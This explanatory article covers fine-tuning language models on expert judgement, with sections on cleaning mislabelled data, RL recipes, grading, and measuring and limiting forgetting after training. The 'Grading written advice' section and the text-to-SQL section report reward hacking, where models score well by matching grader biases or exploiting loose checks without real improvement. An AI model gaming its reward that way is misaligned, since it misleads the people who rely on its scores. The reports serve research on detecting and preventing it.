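In June 2026, the hedge fund Bridgewater and Thinking Machines published an experiment on judgements that investors make easily but struggle to explain. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes six tasks. Three were to judge relevance: of a news article to a senior investor, of a central bank document to the direction of interest rates, and of a research document to an investor's question. The fourth was to decide whether a research document contained new analysis or only repeated boilerplate, and on which page the analysis ended. The other two were to find where the boilerplate began in a document and in an email.

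For example, an article about US stocks falling after President Trump threatened China with tariffs was relevant, but one about his claim to Greenland was not. Both articles mix politics and markets, and a general model has no obvious way to predict which ones Bridgewater would consider relevant.

Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% accuracy when the prompt simply stated each task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote better prompts and reframed some of the questions. For example, they split "relevant" into "relevant and interesting" and "relevant but uninteresting", because news of a small company's stock market debut is financially relevant but of little interest to an investor who studies whole economies. Accuracy rose to the mid-70s, and the best general model reached 78.2%. Automatic prompt optimisation did not improve accuracy further. The investors wanted at least 80%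 before they would trust a system in their daily work.

The first models did poorly because many of their training labels were wrong. Bridgewater had bought the labels from vendors whose labellers were not experts, and the researchers discovered the errors when they read the models' reasoning.

Having investors relabel everything would have cost too much, so the team had them check only the documents where a model disagreed with the vendors' labels. The team trained the model on those labels and then ran it on the same documents. A disagreement meant that either the document was hard or the label was wrong, and an investor decided. The team kept a separate test set for the final scores.

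A tenancy clinic could do the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that non-experts label 5,000 letters and get 750 wrong. The trained model's labels differ from theirs on 900 letters, and the non-experts were wrong on 600 of those. At three minutes a letter, the lawyers can check the 900 in 45 hours, instead of 250 hours for all 5,000. Correcting the 600 errors leaves 150 wrong labels, or 3%. The method works only if training stops before the model memorises the labels, since a model that has memorised a wrong label will reproduce it. It also misses mistakes that the labellers make consistently, because the model learns those as if they were the rule. The lawyers should therefore also check some letters where the labels match. In this example, a random 300 of those would contain about 11 errors.

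The team used the corrected labels to train Qwen3-235B, an open model, by reinforcement fine-tuning. Plain GRPO raised its accuracy from 44.8% to 73.5%, still below the best general model. Three changes to the training method raised it to 84.7%. The table shows the results of removing one part of the method at a time.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 44.8 |
| Plain GRPO | 73.5 |
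| Full recipe | 84.7 |
| Full recipe without interleaved batches | 72.2 |
| Full recipe without the CISPO loss | 74.6 |
| Full recipe without on-policy distillation | 72.4 |
| Full recipe, with the starting model as a fixed teacher | 81.6 |

In interleaved training, each batch of questions comes from a single task, and the six tasks take turns. Training reuses sampled answers, and the model has usually changed a little since it generated them, so the program weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The CISPO loss limits that ratio so that a few extreme tokens can't dominate an update.

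On-policy distillation compares the model's own answers with a teacher's predictions. In Bridgewater's version, this comparison lowers the score:

adjusted score = score − β × average over tokens of (ln P for the model − ln P for the teacher)

An answer lost some of its credit if the teacher gave it a much lower probability than the model did. The teacher was the version of the model with the highest accuracy on validation data so far. Every 20 steps, the researchers replaced it with the current version if that version was more accurate.

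The three changes seem to depend on each other. Removing any one of them lowered the score by 10 to 12 points, to within about a point of plain GRPO. A firm that copied only one or two of them might gain nothing.

The final comparison is easiest to read as errors. The best general model got 100 − 78.2 = 21.8% of the documents wrong, and the trained model got 15.3% wrong:

(21.8 − 15.3) ÷ 21.8 ≈ 29.8% fewer errors

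The trained model still misjudged about one document in seven. It cost 13.8 times less per task to run, but that figure excludes the cost of labelling and training, which a firm would have to recover by running enough tasks.

### On-policy distillation with a stronger teacher

Developers more often use on-policy distillation with a teacher that is better than the model being trained. Thinking Machines compares the training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach, because the player learns only who won. Supervised training on a teacher's answers is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. In on-policy distillation, the novice plays and the grandmaster grades every move.

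On-policy distillation can save a great deal of computation. The Qwen developers used 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning to train a small model to 67.6% on a mathematics competition. On-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that, for the method to succeed, the teacher and student must reason in compatible ways and the teacher must have abilities that are new to the student.

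A firm's private judgement does not meet the second condition because no outside model has learned it. This is why Bridgewater's recipe used the investors' labels to teach the new skill and the teacher only to keep the model from drifting.

### How much the Bridgewater result proves

The right answers in this test are one firm's judgements, and another fund might choose different documents. The test did not measure whether the chosen documents led to better investments. Bridgewater and Thinking Machines both gain from the result, as The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, the platform Bridgewater used to train the model.

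The companies did not publish the number of test documents or any margins of error. If there were 600 documents, each score would have a margin of error of about 3 points, and a lead of 6.5 points would probably be real. They also did not report testing the cheaper option of putting similar labelled documents in a general model's prompt. Their claim that newer general models improve slowly on these tasks rests partly on GPT-5.4, which cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 and was only slightly more accurate. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models.

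Researchers who don't sell a training platform have tested a similar approach in radiology. Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification*, trained three small models to list the diseases mentioned in chest X-ray reports. They used supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 reports, then GRPO on the same reports with a simple program as the grader. The program checked the list of diseases and gave no credit for format if the answer contained no reasoning. The scores below are F1 on 1,000 other reports.

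| Model | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After GRPO as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 43.3 | 64.0 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5 | 80.9 | 80.4 |
| Phi-3 | 40.9 | 60.8 | 65.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the gain. GPT-4o had labelled both the training reports and these 1,000 reports, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4o. On three smaller sets labelled by radiologists, GRPO improved the F1 score in eight of nine comparisons.

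Supervised training on bare labels also made Llama stop giving reasons and just list diseases. GRPO partly restored its explanations. Wei and colleagues found that further supervised training on 200 reports with written-out reasoning gave better explanations than GRPO, though generally less accurate labels. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) reports a more extreme loss from supervised training without reasoning, which cut a model's score on hard health questions from 0.1988 to 0.0004.

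Two radiologists then compared explanations from before and after GRPO, without knowing which was which. One preferred the later version in 30 cases and the earlier in 17, and the other preferred the later version in 18 and the earlier in 11. Neither result is statistically significant alone (sign test, p of about 0.08 and 0.27), but both radiologists preferred the later version more often.

Results from other specialist tests differ on how much reinforcement learning adds. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), a test of clinical tasks, supervised fine-tuning raised a small model's diagnostic accuracy from 26% to 39%. Two kinds of reinforcement training then reached 44% and 42%, but with 50 test tasks these differences could be due to chance. In legal translation, *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found that reinforcement learning consistently beat supervised fine-tuning. A firm should therefore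 test its model after the supervised stage, since it may not need reinforcement training.

### Why unstated judgement suits fine-tuning

General models already knew what tariffs are and where Greenland is. They lacked Bridgewater's view of which news matters, which had never been public.

Judgement also takes less data to teach than facts do. Learning one contract's notice period doesn't help a model with another's, so it needs text about each one. A lawyer's sense of which claims to settle applies to every claim, so each labelled case helps the model judge the others. A program can also grade the model's decisions against the labels, which is much harder to do with answers to open questions of fact.

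Even so, expert prompts raised the general models from about 50% to the mid-70s, and fine-tuning beat the best of them by only 6.5 points. Fine-tuning is for the judgement that remains once experts have written down all the rules they can.

When experts disagree, a model can't consistently match all of them. *REALM* (2026) notes that most training pipelines settle disagreements by majority vote and discard the record of who gave each label, although labellers differ in expertise. A law firm should keep the names so that it can give more weight to its senior lawyers or find out that two of them follow different rules. Experts' judgements also change. If a clinic gets a bigger budget and starts suing over small deposits, its old labels will teach the wrong policy.

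### Wrong labels and wrong rewards

Bridgewater's next project, in August 2026, was on text-to-SQL, which means turning a question in plain English into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. A program can check the answers. Pretraining text contains plenty of SQL, but real questions are ambiguous and every database has its own conventions. People score 92.96% on BIRD, a benchmark for the task.

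In *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report that experts found mistakes in 61.1% of 2,500 examples from BIRD's training data. More than half of the reference queries contained mistakes. For example, one question asked about tweets with over 1,000 likes, but its reference query looked for more than 10. When OpenAI's o3 reviewed the same examples, it was right about 90.6% of the errors it flagged but found only 24.5% of those the experts found. In their technical report on the project, Zhu and Choi write that 16.2% of the experts' first corrections failed a second expert's review.

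Training Qwen3-235B on the corrected examples instead of BIRD's original training data raised its scores on three benchmarks by 12 to 16 points. Kimi-K2.6, another open model, reached 88.55% on a corrected version of BIRD's test questions.

The team then looked for errors in the reward. A query scored 1 if it returned the same result as the reference query, but 32.8% of the queries that scored 1 were not equivalent to the reference. One averaged the prices of individual items when the question asked for a customer's average order value, and it returned the right number only because each of the customer's orders contained a single item. The team added a program that checks whether a query and its reference would return the same result on other databases, and reduced the reward when they would not.

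The model also ignored definitions in its prompt. One prompt defined "sodium-free" as zero sodium, but the model used "less than 5". This kind of error caused 8 of 33 failures in a pilot test. The researchers then required the model to turn each definition into a condition and check its query against it, with a penalty for skipping either step. Afterwards, only 1 of 23 failures had this cause.

With both changes, Kimi-K2.6 reached 91.37% at $0.035 per task. Letting it write 16 queries and choose the most common result gave 92.97% at $0.56. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra scored in the mid-80s and cost about seven or eight times as much. The model is roughly level with people. The test had about 500 questions, so the margin of error is over 2 points, and the human score comes from a different set of BIRD questions.

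A clinic could make the same mistake with appeal deadlines. If a model counts from the date on the notice instead of the date the tenant received it, its answer will be right whenever the two dates match. A grader that checks only the deadline will reinforce the wrong method. Training questions in which the dates differ would expose the error.

Better algorithms don't seem to make up for bad labels. Earlier research had suggested that reinforcement learning worked nearly as well with wholly incorrect labels, but Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) found that 16% of those "incorrect" labels were correct. With these removed, a small mathematics model trained on the remaining labels was 9% less accurate than one trained on clean data. When half the labels were wrong, each of the five improved algorithms tested still lost more than 5% on at least one benchmark.

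### Grading written advice

No program can check a letter of advice, so developers often have a second model grade it against a list of criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a grade as a sum:

grade = true quality + grader's bias + noise

Training raises the model's grades, and it can do so by teaching the model to match the grader's biases. If the grader favours long answers, the model will learn to write longer ones.

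In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often graders wrongly credit answers during training. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models checked the criteria that the grader had newly credited at each stage of training. The share of new medical credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Both graders made similar mistakes, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion or was merely on the right topic.

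Training with a stronger grader did not solve the problem, because the criteria were incomplete. Judges that had the medical criteria preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the criteria, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. All the judges were models, so people might have chosen differently.

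For a tenancy clinic, this means that a list of points a letter must mention is, by itself, a poor way to grade letters. The lawyers should add criteria that deduct marks for errors such as citing a section that doesn't apply. They should also compare some letters from before and after training without using the list. If they prefer the earlier letters, the higher grades after training are misleading.

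Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to produce the same answers without them. This difference should shrink as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. With the weak grader, it stopped shrinking at about the point where real quality peaked, although the grade kept rising.

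Experts' recorded decisions can replace a list of criteria, but the task remains hard. *OpenTumorBoard* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) collects 611 cancer cases from recorded meetings in which specialists agreed on a treatment. A grader model scored other models' conclusions from 1 to 5 by how well they matched the specialists'. A model with 3 billion weights scored 1.58 before fine-tuning, 1.67 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.86 after further reinforcement fine-tuning. The best model without this fine-tuning scored 2.78.

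### Which closed models a firm can still fine-tune

Bridgewater trained open models, whose weights a firm can download and keep. A firm that fine-tunes a closed model relies on the developer to keep offering fine-tuning, and OpenAI is ending its fine-tuning service.

| Date | Change at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Customers who have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train new ones |
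| 23 October 2026 | Planned shutdown of fine-tuned versions of o4-mini |
| 6 January 2027 | Remaining customers can no longer train new models |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shut down, along with their fine-tuned versions |

The October date comes from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page as it stood in August, and the rest from OpenAI's November update. A customer wrote in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, that o4-mini was the only model open to reinforcement fine-tuning. If so, customers have had no model to train with that service since October.

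A fine-tuned model at OpenAI stops working when OpenAI shuts down its base model. A firm considering another developer's closed model should check that model's shutdown date and whether it can export the trained weights. The firm's labelled examples are the safer investment, because it can reuse them to train an open model.

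## Measuring what the model has forgotten

During fine-tuning, the loss or reward measures how well the model does on the new data. It can improve while the model gets worse at other tasks. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on its lawyers' letters could find that the model writes better letters without noticing that its Polish has become worse. To detect that, the clinic would have to test the model's Polish before and after training.

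### Why new training damages old abilities

Leases and recipes share the same weights, so a small update on lease text also changes the loss on recipes, by roughly

change in loss on old text ≈ −learning rate × (gradient on new text · gradient on old text)

The dot is a dot product. It is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, and the model then gets better at predicting both kinds of text. When it is negative, the model gets worse at predicting the old text. Pretraining corrects this damage because recipes soon come up again and their gradient pushes the weights back. Fine-tuning on leases alone includes no recipes, so the damage remains. Mixing in general data, known as replay, corrects some of it, but Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* that replay directly protects only the behaviour its examples cover.

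In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on sums with the number one until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on sums with the number two. After one round of the new sums it could no longer answer the first set, an effect they called catastrophic interference.

Large models usually decline more gradually, and by different amounts in different subjects. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), training Llama 3 8B on LIMO, a small set of worked maths problems, lowered its scores in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Scores fell by 12.0% in engineering, 3.7% in law and 0.1% in business.

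A model's average score across several tests can rise even when its scores on some of them fall sharply. In *CPR for LLMs*, Ki, Nam and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 8,000 school maths problems. Its average on three maths tests rose from 38.3 to 54.9, while its average on three tests of general knowledge and common sense fell from 63.4 to 48.9. The average across all six tests still rose, from 50.8 to 51.9.

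Such losses matter even to a firm that only wants the specialist skill, because a single request often needs both old and new abilities. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), supervised fine-tuning raised a model's share of correct maths answers from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following instructions about format. General scores fell by an average of 33.2 points in those experiments.

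### CapTrack's 28 tests

Most earlier studies of forgetting tested little besides factual knowledge, but Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested much more in *CapTrack*. They fine-tuned seven models that could already follow instructions: Qwen 3 with 4, 14 and 80 billion weights, Llama with 8 and 70 billion, and Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion. Several of the researchers work at Thomson Reuters, which has since used CapTrack on its own legal model.

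Each model was trained on legal data and, in a separate run, on medical data. Supervised fine-tuning used 60,000 examples, half from the target field, and preference training (DPO) used 126,000 pairs, 40% from the target field. The rest was general data. Some models went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO.

The researchers sorted 28 existing benchmarks into three groups:

| Group | Abilities tested |
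|---|---|
| What the model can do | Knowledge, reasoning, use of a text in the prompt, and whether these hold up when a question is rephrased or in another language |
| What it does by default | Whether it answers at all, how much it covers, and how long and how heavily formatted its answers are |
| What it does when following a protocol | Obeying instructions, valid output formats, tool use, long documents, citations, and keeping to what was agreed earlier in a conversation |

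They adapted some of the benchmarks, for instance by having a model reword the questions and by requiring some answers in a fixed JSON format that a program could check.

CapTrack reports each change as a percentage of the starting model's score, so a fall from 80 to 70 counts as −12.5% and a fall from 40 to 30 as −25%. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that this makes strong models look steadier than weak ones that lose the same number of points.

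### Which methods and models forgot most

Supervised fine-tuning did the most damage. When the researchers compared it with DPO, using the same amount and mix of data and the same learning rate, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores by 12.7% and DPO lowered them by 2.7%. They think DPO is gentler because its loss compares the model with the starting model at every step, whereas supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards a fixed answer, however unlikely the starting model was to produce it. Reinforcement fine-tuning with GRPO, which they tried on three mid-sized models, lowered scores by about 4%.

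The table shows percentage changes after supervised fine-tuning on the legal data, averaged over the models in each family.

| Ability | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −2.1 | −13.5 | −2.9 |
| Covering the points an answer needs | −0.9 | −14.1 | −18.5 |
| Length of answers | −3.4 | −35.8 | −39.3 |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −6.9 | −41.3 | −46.5 |

The changes in the last two rows are not necessarily harmful. A clinic may prefer shorter letters without emojis, and CapTrack counts such changes as forgetting, so part of the 12.7% is a change of style. But the Llama and Gemma answers also left out more of what the reader needed. DPO after the supervised stage repaired much of the damage in Llama, where the change in coverage went from −14.1% to +4.8% and the change in instruction following from −13.5% to −1.7%.

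One of the largest falls is also open to interpretation. The researchers cut the last 100 tokens, including the question, from some long prompts and measured how often the models still tried to respond. Gemma's rate fell by 54.9%, mostly because it refused more often. Refusing may be the better behaviour when a prompt contains no question.

The losses in other languages are harder to excuse. Llama's multilingual scores fell by up to 29.4% after supervised fine-tuning. Qwen's also fell, though it was the steadiest family on other measures, while Gemma's hardly changed. A firm could easily miss this kind of loss. When the 80-billion-weight Qwen model was trained on legal data, its MMLU-Pro score rose by 0.4% and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by 0.7%, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. The training did not visibly improve its legal ability either. Its score on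 LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks, changed by between −0.8% and +0.1% under every training method, although a public benchmark may not test what the training was meant to teach.

Larger models did not consistently lose less than small ones, though small models clearly lost more in citing sources. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 30 models, mostly ones that developers had already released, with their starting versions. It found low to moderate forgetting in general, and slightly less in larger models.

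Specialist content does not seem to cause the forgetting. When Thede and colleagues replaced the legal data with Tulu 3, a general training set, overall forgetting was about the same, though it affected different areas. Removing the general half of the legal mixture had mixed effects. LoRA and model merging reduced forgetting but also reduced the gains on legal tasks.

CapTrack relied on GPT-4o-mini to grade 14 of its 52 measures, although swapping in other graders changed the results by only about one percentage point. It also used the same training settings for every model, so a firm that tunes the settings for its own model might see less forgetting.

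### A study that found less damage

In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, a paper for ICLR 2026, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the forgetting in earlier studies came from high learning rates. In one experiment, they trained three models of 3 to 4 billion weights for up to 20 passes on MedCalc, a set of about 10,000 worked medical calculations. They kept the version of each model that did best on MedCalc, then tested its general abilities.

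| Learning rate | MedCalc accuracy (%) | General score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| 0.000001 | 53.4 | 69.2 |

Cutting the rate to a fifth cost 2.4 points on the medical task and saved 31 points of general ability. Lin and colleagues support this with a theorem, which puts an upper limit on the damage for a given gain on the new task:

damage ≤ a × gain + b × gain² × step size

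Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the data. A lower learning rate shrinks the second term but not the first, so the theorem does not guarantee that a low enough rate prevents all damage. A very low rate can also limit performance on the new task, as a rate of 0.0000005 did in one of their maths experiments.

The learning rate cannot explain why CapTrack found so much more forgetting than Lin and colleagues did, because CapTrack's supervised fine-tuning also used 0.000001 and made only one pass over its data. The main difference is what the two teams measured. Lin and colleagues' general score averages at most three tests, covering instructions, school maths and Python programming, and leaves out any test on which the starting model scored below 50%. It doesn't cover conversations, citations, tools or languages other than English. The legal Qwen model would have shown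 a small gain on the instruction test.

The two teams also used different baselines. Lin and colleagues mainly compared a low rate with a higher one, while CapTrack compared each fine-tuned model with its starting model. A low rate can do far less damage than a high one and still leave the model worse than it started.

The two teams' results are closer on the abilities that both tested. Qwen held up well in CapTrack, and two of the three models in the MedCalc table are Qwen models. The third, Gemma, probably lost some general ability even at the low rate, since merging it with its starting model raised its general score from 67.3% to 76.4%. Lin and colleagues did not test large models, so their evidence is weakest for the sizes firms are most likely to use for difficult work.

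A low learning rate is still a sensible default. It doesn't remove the need to test abilities beyond maths, code and instructions.

### A test to run before and after each stage

The test set should cover the abilities that a product needs but the fine-tuning data does not teach. For a tenancy clinic, these might include answering general-knowledge questions, working in its clients' languages, reading long case files, looking up statutes with a search tool and filling in court forms. Public benchmarks can supply some of the questions, but the questions should be as hard as the real work. In CapTrack, performance on single tool calls stayed fairly stable while performance on tasks that needed several calls got worse, and citations kept their correct format but pointed to the wrong source more often.

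Some of the questions should also test abilities that any general data in the training mix doesn't cover. Otherwise the test mostly measures what the model was just trained on. Refusal of harmful requests needs a separate test.

The clinic then runs the starting model on every question, with the prompt and settings the product will use, and saves the answers as well as the scores. It should switch off random sampling, or run the starting model twice to see how many answers change by chance. It repeats the same test after each stage of training, because if it tested only at the end, it would not know which stage had caused a problem.

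The clinic should decide before training how large a fall in scores it will accept. CapTrack classes a fall of 1 to 5% as minor, 5 to 10% as moderate, 10 to 20% as major and more than 20% as catastrophic, and these bands are a reasonable starting point. The invented example below uses 300 questions per row and allows a fall of 5%, except for court forms, where the limit is 2% because a court may reject an invalid form.

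| Ability | Starting model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Total change | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 79 | 80 | 0.0% | −5% |
| Polish and Spanish | 75 | 60 | 64 | −14.7% | −5% |
| Long case files | 70 | 69 | 69 | −1.4% | −5% |
| Statute search | 88 | 80 | 84 | −4.5% | −5% |
| Valid court forms | 96 | 90 | 95 | −1.0% | −2% |
| Average | 81.8 | 75.6 | 78.4 | −4.2% | |

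The average would pass a 5% limit, but the model fails on Polish and Spanish. Supervised fine-tuning caused the loss, and DPO recovered only 4 of the 15 points.

To check whether a change is real, the clinic can count the answers that flipped. Suppose that 51 of the 300 Polish and Spanish answers went from right to wrong and 18 from wrong to right. The net loss is 33 answers, or 11 points. Its margin of error is roughly

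1.96 × √(lost + gained) ÷ questions = 1.96 × √69 ÷ 300 ≈ 5.4 points

so chance is an unlikely explanation. The same sum shows that 300 court forms are too few. With 6 forms lost and 3 gained, the margin is 2 points, about as large as the limit itself. A program can check forms, so the clinic can afford to test a thousand or more.

Flips also reveal losses behind an unchanged score. Harmon and colleagues recommend counting them because remembering one fact does not make up for forgetting another. Suppose the general knowledge test is multiple choice with four options, and the model lost 21 answers and gained 21. Some of those 21 losses were never knowledge. A model that guesses among four options is wrong three times for every lucky hit, so 60 wrong answers before training imply about 20 lucky ones. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions lost through luck as

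(1 − score before) ÷ (options − 1) × (1 − score after) = 0.20 ÷ 3 × 0.20 ≈ 1.3%

or 4 questions out of 300. This is probably too low, because a model that guessed a question before training may well still be guessing afterwards, and would then get about 15 of the 20 wrong. The model has therefore forgotten somewhere between 6 and 17 answers, and the clinic should read them to see whether any matter to its clients.

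A model that answers wrongly after training may still have the ability being tested. When Harmon and colleagues asked simple questions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with continued pretraining on code, it sometimes added stray code after its answer, which made the answer hard to extract. Worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. The clinic can repeat the failed Polish and Spanish questions with a firmer instruction and an example or two. If the scores recover, a better prompt is enough. If they don't, the clinic can retrain with stronger precautions or send those clients' questions to the starting model.

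## Limiting forgetting during training

If a clinic's model has lost its ability to use Polish after fine-tuning, the clinic can retrain it with methods that limit forgetting. Most of these methods make the model somewhat worse at the new skill, so a useful comparison reports both what the model learned and what it lost.

### Lower learning rates and fewer passes

The simplest precaution is a lower learning rate, which preserved much more general ability in the MedCalc experiment. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested how far this can go. They pretrained models with 6 million weights on English, then trained them on Spanish at different rates until each reached the same Spanish loss. Lower rates preserved more English, but each further cut helped less, and the number of steps grew in proportion:

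learning rate × number of steps ≈ constant

Training at a tenth of the learning rate takes about ten times as many steps. Below a certain rate, the clinic pays for extra steps that bring no benefit.

Early stopping adds no training time, but it limits forgetting partly by preventing learning. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting*, trained a model with 3 billion weights on four maths topics in turn. When they cut the training short, the model kept more of the earlier topics but did badly on the last one and on related topics outside the training data. The best stopping point is therefore a compromise, and the clinic can find it only by running both its general tests and its expert questions on each saved version.

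The starting model also matters, because a network needs spare capacity to learn new material. Marek and colleagues pretrained one small model on about 20 tokens per weight and another on 17,000. The first learned Spanish without losing English, with the help of a penalty described below under replay, but the second could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Developers now train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, because small models are cheap to run. If such a model loses abilities at every learning rate, a larger starting model may help, although CapTrack found no consistent advantage for larger models.

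### How LoRA works

LoRA adds its small trained matrices to the frozen weights like this:

new matrix = W + BA

Here W is one of the model's weight matrices. If it has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is as large as W, but training adjusts only

4,096 × 16 + 16 × 4,096 = 131,072

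numbers, or 0.8% of the matrix. The 16 is called the rank. Every row of BA is a mixture of the same 16 rows of A, so a low rank restricts the kinds of change that training can make. B starts at zero, which means that training begins from exactly the starting model. A and B together are called an adapter.

LoRA also reduces computation. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives a count of 3N² multiplications for a pass through a square matrix with N rows in ordinary training, and 2N² + 6NR with LoRA, where R is the rank. For the matrix above, LoRA takes 33.9 million multiplications instead of 50.3 million, or about two-thirds as many.

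But the model's behaviour can still change when W is frozen. Recipes, like the specialist data, are now processed with W + BA, and the training loss doesn't measure how well the model handles recipes.

### Does LoRA learn less?

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with training all the weights of Llama 2 7B on code and on maths, using either billions of tokens of plain text or a smaller set of questions and answers. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in the new field and the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. LoRA had rank 256 unless marked otherwise.

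| Training data | New skill, all weights | New skill, LoRA | General tests, all weights | General tests, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 20 billion tokens of text | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Code, 73 million tokens of questions and answers | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 (rank 64) |
| Maths, up to 20 billion tokens of text | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Maths, 103 million tokens of questions and answers | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

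The skill scores are each method's best, while the general scores come mostly from late in training, so a row does not describe a single model. When trained on plain text, LoRA learned clearly less than full fine-tuning. When trained on questions and answers, it caught up, but for code this took a high rank, and at rank 16 it solved only 35.8% of the programming problems. LoRA preserved 7 to 9 points more general ability than full fine-tuning after training on code, but had almost no advantage after training on maths.

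Thinking Machines later found no gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning in most cases. Its researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on instruction and reasoning data with ranks from 1 to 512, trying many learning rates for each. High-rank LoRA reached the same loss as full fine-tuning, and low-rank LoRA fell behind only after a certain number of steps.

The amount of data explains most of the disagreement. A network can store about 2 bits per weight, and Thinking Machines estimates that typical training text contains at most roughly 1 bit of information per token. A rank-256 adapter covering all layers of Llama 3.1 8B has 0.7 billion weights, so it could hold the information in about 1.4 billion tokens. A rank-16 adapter could hold about 90 million tokens' worth. By this estimate, a rank-256 adapter has ample room for Biderman and colleagues' question sets but not for 20 billion tokens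 of text, which matches the results. The estimate is rough. It suggests that rank 64 should have been enough for the code questions, but the rank-64 adapter solved 41.7% of the problems, compared with 49.7% for full training.

A clinic's data will usually fit within the capacity of a LoRA adapter. Rank 16 is easily enough for the 35 million tokens that a generator might write from a housing code, and a few thousand labelled letters need far less. Reinforcement fine-tuning needs even less capacity, because each answer's score provides only about one bit of information. Thinking Machines found that rank 1 was enough for it.

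LoRA works best with a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning and with adapters on all the layers. Adapters on only the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, did much worse.

### Does LoRA forget less?

Thinking Machines did not measure forgetting, and other results conflict. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods had fitted the new task equally well, so its advantage did not come only from learning less. But at high learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA still lost a substantial amount of old ability, and that adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model recovered about 4 points.

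In a test with 205 million weights, Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less than full training and also forgot more. They used the same low learning rate for every method, which probably limited how much LoRA learned but does not explain the extra forgetting. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) taught a small Qwen model Korean. LoRA reduced forgetting by 12.0% but also reduced new learning by 27.1%.

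LoRA saves memory and computation, but it is an unreliable way to protect old abilities if the clinic uses the adapter for everything. Keeping the adapter separate and switching it off when a request doesn't need it is much safer, because the starting model stays intact. According to Thinking Machines, one server can hold many adapters and use them side by side. Chen and colleagues also say separate modules could reduce forgetting to nearly zero, though they add a small delay to each answer. This doesn't help with a request that needs both old and new abilities, such as a letter of advice in Polish.

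### Replay

With replay, the general text adds a second term to the loss:

total loss = loss on new data + λ × loss on general data

λ sets how much weight the general data gets. The second loss can be the ordinary next-token loss, or it can measure how far the model's predictions have moved from those of a frozen copy of the starting model. The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence:

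KL divergence = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q)

where p is the probability the starting model gives a token and q is the probability the fine-tuned model gives it. Suppose the starting model gives two words a probability of 0.5 each. If fine-tuning shifts them to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.02. If it shifts them to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51.

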